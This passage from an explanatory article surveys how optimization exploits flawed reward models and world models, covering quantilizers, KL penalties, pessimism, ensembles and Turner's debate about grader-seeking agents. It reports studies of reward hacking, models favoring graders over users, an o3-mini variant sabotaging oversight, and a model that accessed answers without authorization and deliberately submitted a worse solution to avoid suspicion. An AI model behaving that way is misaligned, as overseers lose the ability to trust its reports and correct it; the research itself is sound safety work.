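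0.9 × 2.70 + 0.1 × (−5) ≈ 1.9

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does about as well with ten billion options as with ten thousand, whereas best-of-n sampling with 1,000 options had an expected value of about −2. Choosing q is difficult, because at q = 0.001 the quantilizer selects only flaws, and someone who had tested 500 options without finding a flaw would have no reason to avoid that setting.

Best-of-n sampling with a fixed n has a similar guarantee, because it returns no output more than n times as often as the starting policy. With 100 options, its expected harm is at most 100 times the starting policy's. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better than the quantilizer on the proxy. In this example, the quantilizer also does slightly better on true value, 1.9 at q = 0.01 compared with 1.8 for the best of 100.

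### When quantilizing helps

The guarantee is most useful when the proxy's mistakes are overestimates. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true value into the proxy score and everything the proxy leaves out. If the omitted part has an upper limit but no lower limit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, either pure imitation or pure maximizing gives a better one. If it has neither, only imitation gives any guarantee.

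Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper was supposed to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. An agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers so that it could score indefinitely without playing the way the designer wanted.

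The quantilizers, which learned from the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy, beat the maximizers in all three games. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey had expected the best results in pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. But the guarantee didn't strictly hold even there, because the quantilizers had a limited number of demonstrations and could only approximate the distribution they were supposed to sample from.

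MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One problem is that the guarantee weakens with every separate decision. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilizing once over whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but the designers then need a trusted distribution over them.

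A quantilizer's limit on harm also limits its success. If one in a billion of the plans people would make leads to a cure for some cancer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such a plan at most one time in ten million. *Satisficers*, which take the first action whose score passes a threshold, also stop short of the best option. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that both methods would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict all of an agent's planning equally.

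*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is more positive about limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. The agent benefits from writing easy tests if training rewards the two steps together, but not if the tests earn a reward only when an overseer approves of them. The report cites experiments in which this kind of training prevented multi-step reward hacking, but warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

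### KL penalties and early stopping

Chatbot developers usually limit optimization with a KL penalty. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, training maximizes

expected proxy score − τ × KL divergence from the starting policy

A larger τ keeps the policy closer to where it started. The policy that maximizes this expression multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(score/τ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, if one output scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by 2.7.

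The KL penalty is a poor defense against flawed options with very high scores. With the nearly perfect proxy, the expected true value reaches only 0.43 at τ = 1.6, then falls to −0.18 at τ = 1, where a fifth of the choices are flawed. At τ = 0.5, 96% are flawed. The quantilizer got as high as 2.1 because it treats all options above its cutoff alike, whereas the KL penalty lets the probability of the highest-scoring option increase the most.

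Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as *early stopping*, or ending training before the policy has moved too far. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised proxy scores but did not measurably improve gold scores. This widened the gap between the two, and the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments. They warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their training algorithm also discourages large changes from one update to the next, which seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they couldn't explain.

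To stop at the right time, a developer has to know when the true objective peaks, and the proxy score doesn't reveal this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for best-of-n sampling and two related methods, the expected true reward has at most one peak. Its method, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which more selection stops helping. The developer needs true scores as well as proxy scores for a sample of answers, so the method works only if people can judge those answers reliably. (Aouad and colleagues' rule that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons gives a rough starting point.)

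### Why heavy tails defeat a KL limit

A KL limit restricts how much a policy changes on average, but it still allows the policy to make a very rare output many times more likely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this makes the limit useless against some heavy-tailed errors. If the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

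Suppose the chance that an output's error exceeds t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence is only

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15

The policy could instead produce an output with an error above a million once in every 100,000 outputs. The average score would again rise by at least about 10, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0003. Nearly all of its outputs would be only as good as before, so the higher score would bring no real improvement.

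If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 could raise the average score by at most 0.55. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence would make no output more than 1.16 times as likely, while the policy in the example makes some outputs ten million times as likely.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL divergence would both keep growing as the penalty weakens, in which case true value might grow too. A proxy with a maximum score prevents the problem, but can create another where very large gains and losses matter. For example, an agent that trades stocks would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if its reward had a minimum.

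Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They collected scores from two open models for tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot. In most cases the scores looked roughly normal, though one model's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These reward models therefore seem to have light tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts.

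This doesn't make a KL limit safe. If errors have light tails and are independent of true value, weakening the penalty should always improve the result, but Gao and colleagues found that the gold score eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, as they did for the nearly perfect proxy. In one of their examples, true value is normally distributed, and the proxy is exact except on options worth between −1 and 1, where its errors are normally distributed with mean zero. Strong selection then returns almost only these mediocre options. They conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models works as well as it does.

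### Similar actions, different situations

When a system acts over many steps, the usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions and can fail to account for where those actions lead. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan showed such a penalty can be ineffective. Laidlaw and colleagues instead propose penalizing changes in how often the policy visits each situation.

Suppose a canteen chooses its gas line once, on opening day, and the cheap line will burn the building down that night. The old policy picks the cheap line one time in a hundred, and the new policy always picks it. After the fire there is nothing left to decide, so the policies don't differ again. Over 1,000 days, the average KL divergence between their actions is about 0.005 per day. But the share of days the canteen is in ruins rises from about 1% to nearly 100%, and the KL divergence between the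 situations the two policies lead to is about 4.6.

A KL penalty on visited situations addresses a problem with measuring changes in actions, but it doesn't help against heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues point out that their result also applies to this penalty, because a policy can still visit a very rare situation with an enormous score slightly more often.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

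Limits on how far a policy moves also exclude unusual options that are good. *Pessimism* instead lowers each option's score by an estimate of how wrong that score might be. Write a(x) for the amount subtracted from option x, and suppose it is never smaller than the proxy's error there. If c is the option with the highest reduced score and b is truly the best, then

V(c) ≥ U(c) − a(c) ≥ U(b) − a(b) ≥ V(b) − 2a(b)

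The loss is at most twice the amount subtracted from the best option. Unlike the earlier 2ε bound, this one holds even if the proxy is very wrong about other options, provided that a(x) is large enough to cover those errors. If the canteen's model scores sugar and frying fat at 9.8, give or take 7, and fish at 7.5, give or take 0.5, the reduced scores are 2.8 and 7.0, and the program serves fish. However, an excellent new dish may also lose to fish because nobody has tried it.

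In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate a(x) by measuring how unusual an answer is for the reward model. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward.

They tested this with best-of-n sampling on math and reasoning problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, ordinary selection peaked at 79.3% accuracy but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, which is harder and not limited to math, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with ordinary selection and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty.

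On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical-looking of 512 answers worked even better, with 22.1% accuracy. Apparently, the reward model's preferences lowered accuracy on this benchmark, and the penalty helped mainly by outweighing them. The chatbot and the reward model were both small, so the penalty might help less with a better reward model.

Yu and colleagues contrast their method with one that Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, which limits how far the selected answers, taken together, can drift from what the chatbot normally produces. Yu and colleagues say that Huang's method has strong theoretical guarantees but is too conservative in practice, because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

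### Errors that every model shares

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train an *ensemble* of reward models with different random starting points or training data and see where they disagree. Developers can average the models' scores, use the lowest one, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Aouad et al. cite Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. as evidence that such methods can reduce overoptimization.

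An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. Suppose model i's error on some answer is s + eᵢ, where s is the same for every model and eᵢ is its own. Averaging many models makes the eᵢ largely cancel out but leaves s unchanged. The disagreement between two models is

(s + e₁) − (s + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

The shared error s cancels out, so it causes no disagreement between models even when it is large. Five canteen models trained on the same comments may all have learned that sweeter is better and give sugar and frying fat a top rating, in which case their agreement looks like certainty.

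In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of an existing method that relies on disagreement to shared training data. They also measured how much several defenses reduce exploitation and the drawbacks of those defenses. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. In the table, sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means tricks such as writing the expected outputs of visible tests into a program.

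| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defense | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With an averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| With an auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

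The KL penalty removed about two fifths of the added sycophancy, but also about a quarter of the gain in helpfulness. The ensemble removed slightly more sycophancy and reduced helpfulness more. On the coding task, the ensemble reduced gaming more than the KL penalty did and lowered accuracy less. Neither method came close to restoring the honesty the model had before training.

Beigi and colleagues' own method, the auditor, did much better. They trained one policy to exploit the reward model and a second network to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. In later training, they reduced the reward for any answer the auditor flagged as suspicious. This suggests that much of the lost performance comes from applying the same limit to good and bad answers. But they trained the auditor using good answers they had checked against ground truth, which is hard to do when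 people can't recognize the errors.

Pessimism about unusual answers has a similar weakness. An apology or a compliment looks typical, so a penalty for being unusual may barely change its score. The penalty should work best against the sugar-and-fat kind of error, where the search reaches unfamiliar answers.

### The same remedy for false beliefs

Planners with learned world models use pessimism too. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, learn a world model from fixed recordings and then train a policy inside it. MOPO subtracts an estimate of the world model's error from the reward at every step, the same kind of correction that Yu and colleagues make to a reward model's score. MOReL trains several world models and ends the simulated run with a large penalty whenever the policy enters a situation where they disagree too much. Training then doesn't reward the policy for reaching situations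 where the predictions are unreliable. The controller in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment exploited such situations when it made fireballs vanish.

Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch reinvented quantilizers in 2017 for planning in a learned world model. The model's prediction of how well a plan would do served as the proxy score.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied errors about the world in isolation by adding them to a physics simulator. They either blurred the predicted positions of objects or made the simulated robot arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The robot's policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions, the simulator predicted the result of each, and a fixed scoring rule chose one. The rule rewarded progress on the task and penalized safety violations, such as touching a person's hand.

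Over 60 tasks, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 increased the share of runs completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators and to 49.8% with an accurate one. So searching with a moderately wrong world model still helped on average, though not in some groups of tasks. When the simulated arm was too responsive, safe completion on the hardest tasks involving people fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

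Rejecting every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe didn't solve this. With blurred positions, the robot chose an unsafe action that looked safe in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75. Searching more candidates turned up more of the simulator's mistakes, and the rule couldn't detect them because it relied on the same simulator.

Choosing at random among the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped a little. At the best settings, safe completion with 75 candidates rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too responsive. With blurred positions, the improvement was about one percentage point. Khattar and colleagues tested only simulated robots and found that no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

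These remedies work on both kinds of model because they act on the search, regardless of what the score represents. This suggests that planners need protection from errors in their world models as well as in their values. Errors in values are harder to guard against, however. Developers can use recordings of what really happened to check whether a penalty on a world model is large enough, but for a reward model they have only more human judgments, which may share its mistakes.

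## Does an agent with approximate values search for their errors?

Quantilizers, KL penalties and pessimism all restrain a system that would otherwise pick whatever scores highest. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers shouldn't build a system that needs this restraint. He thinks the extreme sensitivity to error is specific to agents whose goal is to get a high score. People have approximate values too, and they don't usually search for the cases where those values would lead them astray.

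### Wanting a high rating and wanting to work hard

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well, and describes two ways the boy might turn out. In one, he cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work and good behavior. He uses a mental model of her to predict how she would rate each plan, and picks the plan with the highest rating. In the other, he cares about working hard and behaving well.

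At first both boys behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that involve being near him a little too highly. The boy who wants high ratings starts spending less time on work and more time near the teacher. As he gets smarter, he finds larger flaws. Perhaps writing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He has every reason to do it, while the boy who wants to work hard has no reason to look for such a trick.

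Turner calls whatever rates the plans a *grader*. Suppose designers want diamonds and build an agent to maximize a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. The agent's goal is then to get high estimates, not diamonds. If the graders are people, a plan that confuses them into writing down an enormous number would achieve that goal.

Turner adds that the problem doesn't seem to get easier when the goal is simple. A superintelligent search would also defeat a grader for planting flowers or petting dogs. If the complexity of human values caused the failure, simple goals should be much safer. He offers no experiment to support this, but it fits the example of the Doom agent, which made fireballs vanish even though its objective was just to stay alive.

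### Values that guide the search

On Turner's account, a person's values are influences on their decisions, built up by experience. Someone who values candy reaches for it when they see it, plans a trip to the shop when hungry, and salivates when they hear the word. If the salivating stopped, they would still value candy. These influences affect which plans the person thinks of and which they drop. No part of the person's mind rates every conceivable plan by how strongly it would excite them, so there is no highest rating for a search to find.

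Small differences in values then lead to small differences in behavior. Turner describes one student who cares slightly more about grades and practices test-taking tricks, and another who cares slightly more about learning and forgets a quiz because of a physics book. Both will probably do well at school. In Garrabrant's example with random numbers, by contrast, a tiny difference in the target sent a strong search to the opposite end of the range.

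An agent that understands its own mind can also protect its values. An agent that wants diamonds may predict that searching through millions of strange plans would turn up one that fools it and leaves it with fewer diamonds, so it decides not to run that search. Turner compares this to a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays at a particular vacation home. If he knows this, he can stay away from the house.

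Turner accepts that such an agent will still make mistakes. He might reject the best of three research projects because he was grumpy when he thought about it, but he doesn't expect to die from an error like that. Similarly, the nearly perfect proxy from the earlier comparison badly overrates one option in a thousand, but it did serious harm only in a large search.

### Where the plans come from

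Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied that considering only a few plans isn't safe in itself. A capable agent's plans are far better than random ones, so some process has strongly selected them, and one has to explain why it selected them for good outcomes and not for something slightly different. If training against a flawed proxy raised the share of bad plans among those the agent considers from one in a thousand to one in ten, a set of five would contain at least one bad plan 41% of the time.

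In Turner's story, the mother somehow gives her son exactly the values she wanted. Shah asks why she didn't get a boy who values difficult work, signs up for harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, developers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward an agent for it, and the agent might come to value pictures. An agent that learned to value pretty, transparent rocks might produce diamonds in training and later fill the universe with quartz. Each agent competently pursues a value that its developers didn't intend, without fooling itself.

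Turner answers that the values have to be fairly good but not perfect, since an agent can lose one of many influences and still want diamonds. Shah doesn't dispute that, but he worries about values that point at the wrong thing altogether. This resembles the earlier disagreement about the fragility of value, where misjudging the importance of health did little harm but omitting health did a lot. Shah also thinks a grader can be imperfect, as long as the agent can't exploit its mistakes. The grader could examine the agent's reasoning and training history as well as the finished plan.

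Shah pressed Turner on what distinguishes the two designs. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent thinks of five changes to its current plan, adopts the first one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary search for a high score. Turner replied that the agents would think of different plans. Training that rewarded diamonds would give an agent ideas about making diamonds, while training that rewarded a grader's output would give it ideas about studying the grader. He admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of the difference. His answer also seems to concede much of Shah's point, because it makes safety depend on the agent's training rather than on how it plans.

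Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, thinks Turner's objection is really to simple graders that are never updated, don't account for signs that a plan is sketchy, and have to grade an enormous range of plans. A grader that compared each plan with a billion remembered cases could lose a few of them without harm, much like the person who values candy. Byrnes also points out that even an agent with no separate grader may understand "diamonds" differently from its programmer, and so see a clever way to make lots of diamonds where the programmer sees an exploit.

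After talking to Byrnes, Turner blamed much of the disagreement on his own unclear writing. He said he objects only to agents whose main or only aim is to get a high output from the grader. Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't such an agent. Byrnes seems right that updating matters, since Wolf and colleagues prevented a collapse by retraining the reward model. But updating helps only if the new judgments are sound, and the evaluators Wen and colleagues studied became easier to mislead.

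Another commenter doubted that a very capable agent would keep relying on the habits Turner describes. Suppose the hardworking boy moves to a tropical island, where he has to study from recorded lectures while his indulgent grandmother bakes him cakes. Few of his habits fit his new life, so he may have to make "working hard" an explicit goal and plan how to achieve it. An agent that does this is again searching for the best way to satisfy an approximate description of what it wants. The objection is serious because the most capable agents are likely to face the most unfamiliar situations.

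### Search during training

Optimization against a proxy can happen during training, when an algorithm changes the policy to produce whatever the proxy scores highly, or after training, when the agent compares plans of its own. Turner's argument concerns only the agent's planning, and he says he isn't criticizing the use of a grader in training.

A policy can learn to exploit a proxy's errors without searching for them. Most of the reward-model failures described earlier happened during training. The small model that answered every math problem with one empty sentence could learn to do this without having a high score as its goal or any knowledge of the reward model's flaw.

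Training may also produce an agent that cares about the grader. Suppose a grader gives one point for each answer it approves, and on 10 of 1,000 training tasks it rejects the intended answer and approves a different one. A policy that always does what the developers intended earns 990 points, while a policy that always does what the grader approves earns 1,000, so training favors the second policy. If the grader were never wrong, both would earn 1,000, and training would still not favor the intended policy.

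Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this effect in o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. They took copies of the model from several stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training, then trained them on invented documents. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In others, the preferences were reversed. The researchers used documents rather than a prompt because the model might have disbelieved preferences stated in a prompt, or suspected a test.

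In one task, the model could finish the work only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The same tendency appeared in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or developers when they conflicted as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

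These results count against Turner's expectation that training wouldn't produce agents that aim at a grader's output. But following what a grader is known to like is different from searching for inputs that fool it. The measurements also don't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or uses it to get something else. The copies of o3 had received no safety training, so a released chatbot might behave differently.

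A newer model came closer to deliberately fooling a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### What a model learns from exploiting its reward

Exploiting a flawed reward in training can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite, as part of the evidence, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid et al. of reward hacking in Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to hack their rewards openly also misbehaved more on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the models coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

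MacDiarmid et al. and other researchers have also tried a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers change the training instructions to permit the behavior the flawed reward encourages. The model may still learn the exploit, but it is less likely to learn that disobeying instructions is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues warn that the method can have unwanted effects on behavior outside training.

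*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) reports a similar change in OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller model. One version learned to exploit its rewards on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. As training went on, it became more deceptive about its use of tools and sabotaged oversight more often. Both behaviors became less common in a comparison version that didn't learn to exploit its rewards. The paper calls this evidence suggestive. It also describes other work in which models that had learned low-stakes exploits found new ones in other tasks and, in some cases, misbehaved more broadly.

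A flawed reward can therefore do harm even if the trained agent plans the way Turner hopes. His argument explains why an agent with roughly good values might not search for errors in them, but not how training on an imperfect proxy would produce those values.

### Which situations the agent will meet

Values that differ slightly from ours are dangerous only if the difference matters in a situation the agent encounters. Carlsmith illustrates this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* by imagining one AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a different concept that led to the same honest behavior throughout training. The second system might lie in some strange case, but it might never encounter that case, and the lie might not be catastrophic. Two honest people may also disagree about odd hypothetical cases, and we don't conclude that one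 of them can't be trusted.

Carlsmith compares recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs with producing the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers do the first well enough to be useful, although they make some mistakes no human would. He thinks the second requires a much more accurate concept of a cat. (Critics of Grace's comparison with faces made a similar point, though Carlsmith notes that image generators give reasonable results when asked for the most cat-like picture.)

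He argues that honesty works more like recognition. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action possible. An AI system could rule out attempts to seize power in the same way.

A filter like this can still fail if the agent searches hard for the most profitable plan that passes it. Suppose it wrongly accepts one dishonest plan in a hundred, independently of the others. If the agent thinks of ten dishonest plans, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one will pass. If it thinks of 500, the chance is over 99%, and the agent will choose a dishonest plan that passes if it is more profitable than the honest ones. In tests by Khattar and colleagues, robots that considered more candidate actions chose more unsafe ones that a faulty simulator had approved. A wider search also leads the agent to more unfamiliar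 situations, which it must judge using its approximate values.

Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and adds that a motive for honesty must be strong enough to outweigh the benefits of lying without making the system too cautious to use. He would also limit the harmful options available to an AI system, so that safety depends less on its motives. He is most optimistic about systems of intermediate ability that follow instructions and have no long-term goals of their own. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AI smarter than people.

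### Imitating people

A system can also learn from human values without trying to maximize a score for outcomes. In imitation learning, it learns to do what people did in recorded examples. The canteen's program would study the cooks' old menus and write similar ones. Its training error is smallest when it produces each kind of menu as often as the cooks did, so proposing sugar and frying fat would not reduce that error. If it gets one menu in a thousand badly wrong, the canteen has about one bad day in a thousand. Used this way, approximate values tolerate error about as well as a world model that only answers questions.

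*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, compares imitation with other designs. In each design, developers use a helper model, such as a reward model, to train or check a main system. The paper rates how able the main system would be to exploit the helper's mistakes and how much incentive it would have to do so.

| Design | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
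|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people judge other AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation with amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools used only for auditing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The researchers say the ratings are subjective, and they didn't measure them in an experiment. But they have evidence that even very capable systems have exploitable weaknesses. They trained an opponent for KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14% of the computation used for KataGo, and the opponent beat KataGo in 97% of their games.

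Developers act on the results of auditing tools, so the incentive for those tools isn't low. If developers stop or adjust a training run whenever a tool finds a problem, they begin to select for systems that the tool doesn't flag. The low rating for imitation doesn't hold if the imitator develops its own goals during training and tries to hide them.

FAR.AI's researchers expect imitation to reach only about human performance, so it offers little hope of improving on people. The canteen's program would copy the cooks' bad habits along with their good ones, and it couldn't evaluate whether a new dish was better than anything they had served.

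Amplification is an attempt to go further by letting an imitator split a hard question into smaller ones and ask copies of itself to answer them. The imitator has an incentive to avoid questions it is likely to get wrong, but one bad answer could spoil the others. If each of 100 answers had an independent 1% chance of being bad, there would be a 63% chance of at least one bad answer.

Chatbot developers already combine imitation in pre-training with optimization in reinforcement learning. If developers want something nobody has achieved, such as a cure for a disease that currently has none, they have no successful examples for a system to imitate. They have to judge which attempts are better, and a system trained to do well by those judgments is again optimizing a proxy.
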